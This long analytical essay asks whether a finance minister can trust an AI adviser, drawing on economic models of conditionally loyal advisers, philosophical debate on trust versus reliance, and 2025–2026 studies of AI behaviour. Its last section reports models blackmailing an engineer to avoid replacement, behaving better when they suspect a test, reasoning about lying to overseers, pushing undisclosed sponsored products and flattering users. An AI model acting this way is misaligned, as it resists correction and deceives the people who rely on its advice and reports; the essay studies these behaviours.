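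The effect depends on how much the current decision matters. In Morris's model, if the decision is important enough, there is an outcome in which a loyal adviser always tells the truth, because misleading the principal now would do too much harm. If it is unimportant enough, no outcome conveys any information. A loyal adviser would therefore be most inclined to slant its advice on the routine decisions that make up the minister's record. This is the opposite of the pattern she fears, and it gives her some reason to take an unusually bold recommendation about the reserves seriously.

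But a disloyal adviser would also want a history of restraint, so the principal still can't tell from that history which kind of adviser she has. The direction of the suspected bias matters too. Morris finds that if the bad adviser's preferences differ from the principal's but don't lean in a particular direction, the honest adviser's concern for its reputation gives it a reason to tell the truth.

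### When competence is no longer in doubt

A reputation for honesty restrains a hostile adviser as long as that reputation is useful to the adviser. Schottmüller (2016), in *Too good to be truthful*, argues that a reputation for competence can make an adviser less restrained. In his model, the adviser recommends one of several options in each period. One option suits the principal and one pays the adviser a bonus, but these are usually different options. The principal doesn't know whether the adviser is competent. She learns only whether the recommended option suited her, and then decides whether to fire the adviser.

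If the person being advised doubts the adviser's competence, the adviser has to give good advice to keep its post. If she is nearly sure the adviser is competent, she will blame a bad result on bad luck, so the adviser can give bad advice and take the bonus. For example, suppose competent advisers are right 90% of the time and incompetent ones 50%. A bad result would lower her confidence in the adviser's competence from 60% to 23%, but if she had started at 99.9%, it would fall only to 99.5%.

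Schottmüller concludes that the principal values an adviser most when she is unsure whether it is competent. She fires an adviser that is probably incompetent, but she sometimes also fires one that is almost certainly competent, because she expects it to have started serving its own interests. He illustrates this with Jack Grubman, a financial analyst who gave AT&T a "buy" recommendation as part of a plan to get his children into a prestigious preschool. In 2003 the regulator banned him from the industry for life. When a company hired him as a consultant a year later, its share price rose, so investors evidently still thought he was competent.

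No advisers in this model are loyal, and only the fear of dismissal stops them from taking the bonus. An adviser therefore can't give useful advice if both sides know when the relationship will end. It would take the bonus in the last period, so the principal would fire it beforehand, which would remove its reason to behave well in the period before that, and so on back to the start. The minister's position is better if she thinks that some advisers are loyal. But several hundred correct recommendations have left her with almost no doubt that her adviser is competent, and a failed defence of the currency would do little to change that.

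### An experiment on credibility

These models assume that advisers calculate well. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) tested what people do by putting 690 of them into groups of one adviser and five investors. Each investor could keep 7 units of money or invest them. An investment paid the number of people who invested plus a quality score between 0 and 5, which the investors didn't know. The adviser saw an estimate of the score, which in most versions was right 80% of the time, and told the group whether to invest.

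The adviser earned 10 if all five invested and 2 otherwise, except at a quality of 0, where it earned 10 only if nobody invested. The adviser's interests clashed with the investors' at a quality of 1, where full investment left each investor with 6, and to a lesser extent at 2, where the investors only broke even. The groups played ten rounds without advice and twenty with it. Each adviser then played another twenty rounds with a new group, which saw the adviser's record.

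In the first twenty rounds with advice, across the four main versions of the experiment, only 14% of advisers consistently recommended investing whenever it would have paid them. Another 29% held back when the estimate was 1 or below, 24% were even more cautious, and the rest followed no consistent rule. In groups that had got used to investing little, advisers who held back at 1 or below were more than twice as likely as the others to earn above the median.

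In another version, a computer recommended investing whenever the estimate was above 0, which in theory is the best rule for an adviser whose group always follows the advice. Investors followed the computer's advice 67% of the time, compared with 80% for human advisers in the basic version. The computer's rule didn't significantly raise the adviser's earnings, and it left the investors worse off.

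Investors also punished bad advice. After an adviser recommended investing at a quality of 0 or 1, fewer investors followed the next two recommendations to invest. The effect on the third was weaker and not statistically significant. Advisers' records carried over to new groups. When advisers told their second group to invest, an average of 4.08 out of five investors did so if the adviser had given the first group no bad advice, 3.83 if the adviser had given it once, and 2.92 if the adviser had given it more often.

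This is good evidence for the first half of Sobel's account, in which advisers give up small gains to remain credible. It is much weaker evidence for the second half, because every round had the same stakes and no adviser had a larger prize to wait for. Participants also earned only about $24 on average. And everyone knew what the adviser stood to gain, whereas the minister doesn't know her adviser's aims.

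Some of the punishment may have had little to do with honesty. Investing paid only if others also invested, so people had reason to follow an adviser they expected others to follow. When Cooper and colleagues gave investors the same estimate as the adviser, so that the adviser had nothing to reveal, an average of 4.00 investors still followed a recommendation to invest, compared with 4.01 in the basic version.

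### Where an AI adviser may not fit the model

The enemy in Sobel's model is patient, keeps track of its reputation, knows which decision matters most, and has the same aims throughout. An AI adviser might lack any of these traits, and the minister would be better off if it lacked some of them.

In the two-stage example, an enemy that expects her to follow clean advice is patient enough to wait only if it values a gain at the second stage at more than a fifth of an equal gain now. Similarly, it waits only if the chance that it will still be advising her when the crisis comes is more than a fifth. If the ministry was very likely to replace it before then, the enemy would do better to lie about the auction. Frequent replacement might therefore expose disloyal advisers early. But this assumes that the adviser wants the gain for itself. An adviser that wanted the country to abandon its currency,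 for example, might leave the decisive lie to a successor with the same aim.

An AI system may start each conversation with no record of earlier ones, but it can still benefit from a reputation for accuracy because the minister remembers its good recommendations. To exploit that reputation, it only has to recognise a large decision when it meets one. A fixed rule of being honest only about sums below £1 billion would produce the same conduct as a careful plan.

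It matters much more whether the adviser can tell which decision is decisive. An enemy that couldn't distinguish the auction from the reserves would have to use one rule for both. If the minister followed its advice until she caught it lying, its best rule would be to lie 80% of the time. Its expected total gain would then be only 1.8, compared with 9 from waiting, and four in five enemies would be caught lying at the auction. Accurate advice on the auction would lower the minister's doubt from 40% to about 12%. But an enemy would be unlikely to mistake a question about spending most of the foreign reserves for one about an auction date.

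The adviser may also have no stable aims. If its aims varied at random from one conversation to the next, a hostile version would have no reason to hold back from misleading her about an auction, because later versions wouldn't share its purpose. A long clean record would then be strong evidence that hostile versions were rare, but it wouldn't be evidence against aims that emerged only when the stakes were high.

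If the adviser has no aims, it can't gain by being accurate, and the economists' explanation of its good record doesn't apply. Yet it could still behave like Sobel's enemy without planning anything, because selection can produce the same pattern of advice as the enemy's patience. If ministries keep the systems that do well on decisions they can check and discard the rest, a system that slants its advice on every decision will soon disappear, while one that slants it only on the largest decisions will survive.

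## Can an AI adviser be trusted, or only relied on?

If the minister's adviser slants its largest recommendations only as a result of selection, it would be odd to say that it betrays her. Many philosophers go further and say that nobody can trust an AI system in the first place. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". One of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

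### The case for reliance only

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reduce Metzinger's kind of argument to two premises before rejecting its conclusion. The premises are that something is trustworthy only if it has the right motivations, goodwill or moral obligations towards the person who trusts it, and that AI systems have none of these. The argument implies that neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" applies to AI systems, just as colour words don't apply to numbers.

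In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) thinks an AI system can meet three of the conditions for trust. A passenger in a self-driving car can be confident in it, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But most accounts also require that the trusted party could betray us and that it acts from a suitable motive. On "affective" accounts such as Baier's, the motive is goodwill, and Ryan argues that AI lacks the emotions goodwill requires. On "normative" accounts, the trusted party does what it ought to do, and he argues that we can't hold AI responsible for its actions.

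That leaves "rational" accounts, which treat trust as a prediction, regardless of motive. Ryan accepts that AI meets their conditions but says these accounts describe reliance rather than trust. He supports this with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, recounted in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of his paper. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They may consider him reliable but not trustworthy.

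*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2025) makes the same point about medicine. Unlike a human clinician, an AI system has no goodwill towards patients and no motivation to act in their interests, which may be partly why some people are uncomfortable trusting it with important medical decisions. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) draws on the epistemology of trust to argue that generative AI does not meet the conditions for a trustworthy source of information.

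Ryan also has practical reasons for avoiding the word "trust". He thinks talk of trusting AI encourages people to attribute human qualities to it and diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. He thinks we can rely on something without either trusting or distrusting it, so he isn't recommending distrust.

### Is a reliability score enough?

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, agree with Ryan and add that we don't need morally trustworthy AI. In their view, to trust someone is to expect her to do the right thing for the right reasons. An AI system can't recognise moral reasons, but it can be reliable, meaning that it succeeds at its task and would succeed in relevant situations that haven't arisen.

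Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each phone call alleging that someone has mistreated a child. The score predicts whether child welfare services will be involved in the case in the long term. If the score is above a threshold, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise, a human screener decides whether to investigate. She may have information the tool lacks, such as that two parents in a custody dispute keep reporting each other.

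The screener has to judge how far to rely on the score. Dorsch and Deroy argue that she needs to know how reliable the tool is, and that making it seem moral wouldn't help her. They suggest giving her a measure such as the tool's F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of the cases it should flag that it catches. They cite experiments suggesting that people calibrate their reliance better when they see such measures.

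This is convincing for a screening tool, and Dorsch and Deroy limit their argument to systems trained on data with known right answers. The minister has no such data about spending most of the reserves. Like an accuracy rate, an F1 score can also be high even when the adviser makes the mistake that matters most. Suppose the ministry scored its adviser on 1,001 yes-or-no questions, 500 of which had the answer yes, and the adviser's only mistake was to recommend spending the reserves when it shouldn't have. The adviser's F1 score would still be about 0.999.

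Their definition of reliability requires more than a good score. A conditionally loyal adviser isn't reliable in their sense, because it would fail in a relevant situation that hasn't arisen yet. So the minister could describe her worry as one about reliability, but she couldn't settle it by checking the score.

Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, discusses a related dispute between two philosophers, Baron and Fan. Baron claims that we can appropriately trust AI systems nobody can explain, as long as we have a sound inductive basis for doing so. Fan replies that their opacity rules this out. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Even if Baron is right, the minister's record of bond auctions gives her a sound inductive basis for trusting the AI only on similar decisions.

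### Carroll on building systems without goodwill

Nicholas George Carroll argues that developers could one day build AI with something like goodwill, but shouldn't. According to a summary of his paper in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, he distinguishes three things that Baier's "goodwill" might mean: an absence of ill will, friendly feelings, or treating someone's dependence as a compelling reason to act. Current systems have none of these. They don't meet even the first, because in his sense only something able to act on ill will can lack it.

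Carroll objects to giving machines goodwill because any disposition, however robust, may occasionally fail to show itself. When a bookshelf collapses, its owner suffers a malfunction, but if an artificial nanny has friendly feelings towards a child and one day acts without them, the family suffers a betrayal, which Carroll thinks is a deeper harm. People can choose whether to build machines that are able to betray them, a choice they don't have about other people.

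The comparison with a bookshelf seems to be the weakest part of the argument. A bookshelf makes no choices, whereas a nanny has to decide whether a fever needs a doctor and whom to let into the house. If she doesn't decide out of concern for the child, she must decide on some other basis. An artificial nanny trained to keep parents satisfied might learn to hide a child's injury from them. This might not count as a betrayal of the parents in Carroll's sense, but the child would be no safer than if it did.

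### Trustworthiness based on function

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) argue that accounts based on goodwill are modelled too closely on human beings. People can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer doesn't seem to depend on whether it has a psychology. On their view, being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations. AI systems don't make promises, but they have functions, and a thing's function implies what it should do. The heart's function is to pump blood, for example, so a heart that doesn't beat at a normal rate isn't working as it should.

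Simion and Kelp considered adapting Hawley's commitment account of trustworthiness by treating a system's design plan as its commitments. But a cancer-diagnosis system with a design flaw that stopped it from recognising the most common tumours would still be working as designed, so it would count as trustworthy. Hawley also allows people to be trustworthy by avoiding commitments, but Simion and Kelp reply that nobody would call a self-driving car trustworthy if it never undertook to drive anywhere.

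The philosopher Fei Song objects that if AI systems can be trustworthy in this way, they can also betray us, which seems wrong. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, question whether this follows and doubt that it would be so strange if it did. They take betrayal to involve the failure of a normative expectation, which is an expectation about what someone or something should do, and functions give us such expectations. They also point out that people say they trust their own well-kept car and distrust their neighbour's old one. Anyone who thinks these people are mistaken has to explain why the mistake is so common.

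Kelp and Simion add that some AI systems diagnose certain cancers much better than doctors, and that patients may refuse to rely on these systems unless they trust them. That is a good reason to want patients to accept accurate diagnoses, but it doesn't show what trust is.

J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup both raise YouTube's recommender system as a harder case for Kelp and Simion. Carter says it is optimised to keep people watching, so it could fulfil its function perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that it would then be trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because that isn't its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who promptly carries out a killing his boss ordered.

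This is consistent, but the gang member is trustworthy from his boss's point of view and not from his victim's, so the minister needs to know whom her adviser's function serves. Simion and Kelp say that things can acquire functions through a history of success and positive feedback, as hearts did. If ministries have kept the adviser because its checkable recommendations turned out well, then it is still in use because it was right about auctions. Honesty about matters nobody could check has played no part in that success, so it may not be part of the adviser's function.

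Kelp and Simion also say that things ought to fulfil their functions only in normal conditions. A satellite navigation device that nobody installs in a car hasn't violated any obligation. If a currency crisis falls outside the adviser's normal conditions, the adviser could fail the minister during the crisis and be no less trustworthy. Kelp and Simion could answer that the company designed the adviser for crises too, and that the practical interests of the people asking help decide which tasks count in their theory. The minister could then ask whether the adviser is trustworthy on the reserves specifically, but she would again be asking how it is disposed to act in a crisis.

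### Changing the concept of trust

Zanotti and colleagues keep the word "trustworthy" for AI but give it a separate meaning. They think reliability alone is not enough. A system for detecting skin cancer may do very well in tests and then do worse on patients with dark skin, and if it gets a diagnosis wrong, it may be unclear who is responsible. So they add ethical requirements from the European guidelines, including fairness, transparency and human oversight.

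They see a common core in trusting people and trusting AI. In both cases, someone is vulnerable and needs more than reliability to reassure her. If a colleague called Jessie holds an old ladder while you climb it, Jessie's moral obligation not to let you fall on purpose gives you a further guarantee. The ethical constraints on an AI's design and use are supposed to provide a similar one.

The two guarantees cover different risks, though. Jessie's obligation covers what Jessie might choose to do, whereas a perfectly fair system could still steer its user towards some other goal. Transparency would help if it revealed the system's goal, and oversight would help if someone could check the advice in time, but the minister has neither for the reserves.

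Andrea Ferrario and his co-authors define trust without mentioning motives or ethics. In Zanotti and colleagues' description of this view, a physician using medical AI first relies on the system while monitoring its performance. She trusts it once she is willing to rely on it without seeking further information about what it can do. Trust is therefore a property of her reliance. Ferrario and his co-authors call this "simple trust", or "reflective trust" if she also believes that it is justified.

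This describes a change that matters in practice, such as when the minister's staff stop reworking the adviser's auction dates. But a conditionally loyal adviser would gain most from this kind of trust. In a paper also called *Trustworthy AI*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs warn that, on one interpretation of trust, encouraging people to trust AI systems would be irresponsible because it would promote a negligent attitude towards safety. Ferrario could answer that people should stop monitoring only when they have good grounds. The minister would then have to ask whether her grounds cover the reserves as well as the auctions.

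Viehoff's *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) treats the dispute partly as a question of which concept of trust would be most useful. He asks how well each one separates trust from reliance, explains behaviour, fits people's emotional reactions and accounts for distrust. Whether some familiar cases count as trust depends on the concept used. Baier thought that Kant's neighbours only relied on his regular habits. For the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, trust is reliance with an "unquestioning attitude", so the neighbours would have trusted Kant once they stopped wondering whether he would keep to his routine.

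Viehoff thinks that either a broad or a narrow concept of trust would do if everyone understood which one they were using. In practice people don't, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) deliberately uses "trust" more broadly than most philosophers do, partly to match everyday language. Viehoff notes that the narrow concept makes it harder to *distrust* things that aren't agents, a drawback its defenders have overlooked.

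The minister, for example, can hardly call the adviser unreliable after several hundred correct recommendations, but she suspects that it would serve some other aim if enough were at stake. People would ordinarily call this distrust. Ryan could tell her not to rely on the adviser for the reserves, but that would state her decision without giving her reason for it.

### The developer as the trusted party

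If trust requires someone who can have goodwill and take responsibility, the obvious candidates are the people who made the system. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes a "duality of trust" in which people rely on a technology and trust its supplier. Philip Nickel, whose view Viehoff discusses, holds instead that a doctor who gives a diagnostic tool discretion over something valuable trusts the tool itself. She expects it to serve its purpose, but if it fails, she blames its designer.

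Song proposes trusting the whole network of people and machines, provided that the members capable of goodwill are trustworthy and the others are reliable. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can be systematically racist or sexist even when every part meets this standard.

Trusting the company has advantages for the minister. Its staff can make promises to her, and she can resent them or take them to court if they break those promises. But the company has its own aims. A recommender that keeps people watching may be doing what its owner wants, and an adviser that served the company in the same way would not reassure the minister.

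Even a company with perfect goodwill might fail to give its system the aims it intended, just as an honest recruitment agency can recommend a treasurer who turns out to be a thief. Suppose the minister is certain that the company means well, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the adviser picked up some other aim in training that would make it mislead her about the reserves. On the earlier figures, she should defer only if the chance of being misled is below about 1%, so she should not defer to the adviser even though she trusts the company completely.

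The company could offer to pay for any losses, which would give it a strong reason to test the adviser carefully. But that promise is worth only what the company can afford, which may be far less than a country's reserves. She might also have to prove that the bad recommendation wasn't an honest error.

### Thermometers and systems with goals

A thermometer may give a wrong reading because it is cracked or because someone held it in the wrong place. The error doesn't depend on what the reading will lead people to do. A nurse who knows how accurate the thermometer has been under similar conditions can rely on it without considering its motives, because it has no motives or anything that functions like them.

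Here, a system pursues a goal if it selects its outputs by their predicted results. The YouTube recommender, as Carter describes it, is close to this. If a false claim keeps a viewer watching longer than a true one, a system optimised for watching time will tend to recommend the false one. It has no intention of harming the viewer, but unlike the thermometer's errors, its bad recommendations occur where misleading the viewer keeps them watching.

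Baier feared that people with discretion could pass off ill will as an honest exercise of judgement. An AI adviser could expose a minister to the same danger without any ill will. Suppose again that the adviser favours whatever gets its contract renewed, and that a failed currency defence would hurt its chances of renewal less than an unpopular devaluation. It would recommend the defence, and if an honest explanation would also put the contract at risk, it would give a misleading one.

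Baier partly anticipates this, since her definition covers a lack of goodwill as well as ill will. Her shopkeeper doesn't hate his customers when he sells them bad meat, but he has wronged them and they can resent him for it. The minister has still lost the reserves, but if the adviser is only a mechanism, she has no such complaint against it.

So Ryan may be right that the minister can only rely on her adviser, but that doesn't mean she can ignore what drives it. He associates concern about motives with trust, and prediction with reliance. But people sometimes need to know someone's motives to predict what they will do, as Potter's employer shows. His staff don't trust him, but they would be wise to find out that he behaves well only because of the law, since they would then know to worry if parliament repealed it. The minister is in the same position with her adviser.

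Ryan could fairly reply that he was writing about *narrow* AI, which performs specific or limited tasks, and that he regarded AI with general human abilities as speculative. But recommending videos is a narrow task, and a system can do it against the viewer's interests. Whether an adviser's aims can differ from its principal's depends more on what it selects its outputs for than on how many subjects it covers.

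### Goodwill without feelings

The minister needs the adviser to remain disposed to serve her aims as the stakes change, even when it could advance some other aim by misleading her and nobody would find out. We can call this *robust willingness*, and it doesn't require the adviser to be fond of her.

Earlier, *w*(*x*) denoted the chance that the adviser recommends the right answer once it has worked that answer out. This chance must be close to 1 on every decision the minister might hand over, not just on average.

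This condition doesn't involve feelings, and different kinds of systems could meet it. One might give the minister's aims more weight than anything else it could achieve. Another might have other aims but follow a rule never to mislead her, whatever the gain. A third might aim only to forecast accurately, which would make it more like a thermometer and closer to what Carroll recommends. The minister would then have to decide for herself what to do with its forecasts.

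*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) looks for a substitute closer to Jones's account of trust between people. It identifies three things someone might be able to observe about a system: whether it is competent, whether it knows that a person is relying on it, and whether this knowledge plays the right part in its reasoning about how to act. The last is the hardest to define and detect, and the paper suggests research on explaining AI systems' decisions might help.

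How this knowledge affects the system matters a great deal, because learning that nobody can check its advice could make a loyal adviser more careful and a disloyal one more willing to mislead. An adviser with an unbreakable rule against misleading the minister might not respond to the knowledge at all, and she could still safely rely on its honesty. Responsiveness to reliance is therefore just one possible source of robust willingness.

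The disposition also has to be directed at the right aims. An adviser that loyally pursued the wrong target could lead the minister to lose the reserves, as could the adviser committed to an exchange-rate band. Someone with goodwill might notice the mistake and ask the minister about it, and a substitute for goodwill would need to do the same.

An AI adviser with robust willingness and enough competence would give the minister what she needs from goodwill when she decides whether to follow its advice, but she would still lack something that a loyal human adviser provides. If the governor of her central bank gave her ruinous advice, he would owe her an explanation, and he could apologise or resign. If he had betrayed her, she would be right to resent him. If Ryan is correct that we can't hold an AI system responsible, she has to hold the company and the officials who bought the system responsible,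 and also herself, because she signed the order.

The loss is also practical. An adviser that felt neither shame nor fear of blame would have to stay willing without them, unless its makers found another way to support its willingness.

Ryan would probably classify robust willingness as a form of reliability. He could do so consistently if he accepted that people who merely rely on something may still need to know what drives it. Dorsch and Deroy could say their definition of reliability already covers robust willingness, since a reliable system would also succeed in situations that haven't arisen. But they explain reliability as consistent *competence*, and an adviser that works out the right answer and withholds it isn't incompetent, so they would need to add willingness to their account.

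Simion and Kelp could call the adviser trustworthy as long as its function is to serve the minister. They would also say she has lost less than Ryan thinks, because that function entitles her to expect loyalty and perhaps to feel betrayed if the adviser is disloyal. Song would say the adviser is reliable but not trustworthy until it has the right kind of agency and a will that can be good.

Carroll would advise against building an adviser that treats the minister's dependence as a compelling reason to help her, because it would have goodwill in the third of his senses. That might be good advice if the alternative really were as simple as a bookshelf. But if the alternative is an adviser that pursues some other goal and gives her dependence no weight, she would avoid the possibility of betrayal by accepting a greater risk of losing the reserves.

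## Do current AI systems act differently when the stakes or the audience change?

Researchers can put a language model in a simulated office or shop, change who gains from its work or who seems to be watching, and count how often it behaves differently. They use simulations because they cannot put a country's reserves at risk to find out whether an AI adviser stays willing to help. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that models often do behave differently, but the reasons are less clear.

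Suppose an adviser gives good advice on auctions and bad advice on the reserves. It may have an aim of its own that it has concealed. It may be serving the company that built it, or a sponsor who pays that company. It may be reacting to some feature of the situation, such as the wording of the question, without pursuing anything. Or the question may be too hard for it. An experimenter can partly separate these explanations by changing one feature at a time:

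| Explanation | What should change the advice |
|---|---|
| Hidden aim | Whether bad advice would further the aim, and whether anyone would notice |
| Developer's or sponsor's aim | What the sponsor asks for, or what the developer rewarded in training |
| Sensitivity to context without an aim | Wording, format and other details, even if nobody gains |
| Plain error | How hard or unfamiliar the question is |

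### Conduct in scenarios that seem real

In 2025 Anthropic published a set of tests for what it called agentic misalignment. In the best-known test, according to Fortune (2025), the researchers placed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and let it read internal emails. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The model often resorted to blackmail. The Jerusalem Post reported blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of tested scenarios.

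Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* reports the result most relevant to the minister's problem. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer 55% of the time when it said it was really deployed, and 6.5% of the time when it said it was in a test. Anyone who saw only the runs it called tests would have underestimated the rate in the others by a factor of more than eight.

The comparison suggests that the model behaves well when it thinks people are watching, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, not assigned at random. Perhaps longer or more careful reasoning made the model both more suspicious and more restrained, in which case the suspicion didn't cause the restraint. Anthropic's researchers also said that they had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm", whereas a real office would usually offer other options.

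Asking a model what it believes can also change the belief. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether AI agents would cover up crimes, with an added sentence asking each model to say whether it was in a test. The transcripts showed signs that models treated this request as evidence that they were being tested.

A model may not have one settled belief about whether its environment is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) ran several models in simulated environments. Most of them considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated, and the same transcript often contained both statements that they were and statements that they weren't. The investigation also notes that suspicion could distort results, because a model may misbehave more than it would in real use if it thinks a service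 is fake, but behave better if it recognises a test of its alignment.

*SayDo* (2026), which tests models on hazardous requests in chat and while controlling simulated robots, found a smaller gap than Anthropic did. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes. Recognising a test only improves a model's conduct if the model also guesses correctly what the testers want. In one episode, a model reasoned that the correct behaviour in a test might be to refuse to pour a substance, then decided that the testers probably wanted it poured, and poured it.

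### How often models recognise a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of training models not to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue other aims. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that rare but serious failures remained after this training. It adds that the models often became more aware of being evaluated, which can suppress visible scheming without changing their underlying aims.

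Part of this *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, had arisen earlier. In a follow-up post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers examined a period of o3's training when they rewarded the model for solving hard problems, before any safety training. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

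The same stretch of training increased a wider habit the post calls *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model's conduct. In one scenario, the model had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately. It wrote, "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie", and then wondered whether a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets. The rate of misconduct in that scenario ended up close to where it started, so more reasoning about oversight didn't lead to better behaviour.

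In another scenario, testing whether the model would falsify a log, misconduct fell from 95.2% of runs late in this stretch to 0.7% in the released model. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The released model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. The fall in misconduct is consistent with both, just as the minister's record is consistent with both a loyal and a conditionally loyal adviser. OpenAI says it is still working on how to distinguish the two.

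Ordinary tests are also easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of that model's work as tests or real use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of standard test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. They relied largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The model can therefore tell the difference when asked, but does not necessarily consider it unprompted. In real conversations, it wrote about being in an alignment test only 0.018% of the time.

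Williams and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by replaying the openings of real conversations and letting an unreleased model write the next reply. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted rates of misconduct correlated strongly with the rates after release (*r* = 0.91). For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no better overall than assuming the rates had not changed since the previous model. The method did better on the kinds of misconduct whose rates had changed most.

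The method's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most such errors to differences between their simulation and the real service.

So an AI system's conduct in ordinary cases can predict its conduct in other ordinary cases fairly well, which is what the minister needs for bond auctions. But rare failures are a problem here too. Williams and colleagues warn that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to catch a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

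### Advice that serves a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) created a conflict of interest for language models acting as flight-booking assistants. A background instruction encouraged each model to favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission, but left the choice to the model. A customer then asked the model to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

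Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. In a second experiment, the customer asked for a particular flight, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. When they mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, so checking those claims would not have revealed the omission.

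The researchers chose the sponsored airlines at random for each trial, so these results fit the sponsor's aim better than any aim of the model's own. But neither aim explains why GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often, in many cases over 90% of the time, when Wu and colleagues told them to act only in the customer's interest. A model weighing the customer's interest against the company's should have recommended it less often. Perhaps the models misread the extra instruction, or it drew their attention to the sponsorship.

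*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated these experiments on twelve models and found that a user's request for a table, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them. The exception was a sponsored product likely to harm the user, such as a predatory loan, which GPT-5.1 had recommended 71% of the time in the original study. A strong hidden aim would presumably be harder to remove. The minister can also ask for a table, but she has no figures for the outcomes of a currency defence that she could compare as easily as a traveller compares two prices.

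In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of participants chose one. When a chatbot only displayed them first, 26.8% did, which was not significantly more. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, 61.2% chose a sponsored book.

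A warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the share who chose a sponsored book only to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its persuasion, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias. Participants who had faced persuasion were about as likely as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. Advice like this could therefore earn a good record if the minister's staff scored it by how satisfied they were afterwards. The experiment doesn't show how much a chatbot could sway people on decisions more important than choosing a free book.

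### Advice that serves approval

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, flattering advice left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated the flattering advice as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

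This kind of selection could produce a conditionally loyal adviser without any plan. If users prefer flattery, and developers train models on what users prefer, training will favour models that flatter. This can happen without the developer intending it, since flattery is one way to get the satisfied customers it wants. An AI adviser could then advise a finance minister known to favour a strong currency to defend it because ministers like her have tended to approve of such advice. Her approval would raise the adviser's standing before the result of the policy was known.

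### Experiments that change the stakes

Few experiments vary the size of the stakes directly. Wu and colleagues came close by changing both the sponsor's commission (1%, 10% or 20% of the fare) and the customer's wealth (from $400 to $200,000). They fitted each model's choices to the formula

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price ÷ wealth) + γ × commission

where α is the model's baseline preference, β its sensitivity to the customer's loss and γ its sensitivity to the company's gain. Most models responded to the customer's loss. Their response to the commission was less consistent, though models that already recommended the sponsored flight almost every time had little room to respond.

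This is mildly encouraging, because the minister wants an adviser that holds back more when the principal has more to lose. A follow-up test was less encouraging. When customers had only enough money for the cheaper flight, models recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average, and some reasoned that a customer who couldn't afford a ticket was unlikely to buy it. When customers could afford neither flight, the rate rose to 31.5%. Some of the apparent concern for customers may therefore be an effort to make a sale.

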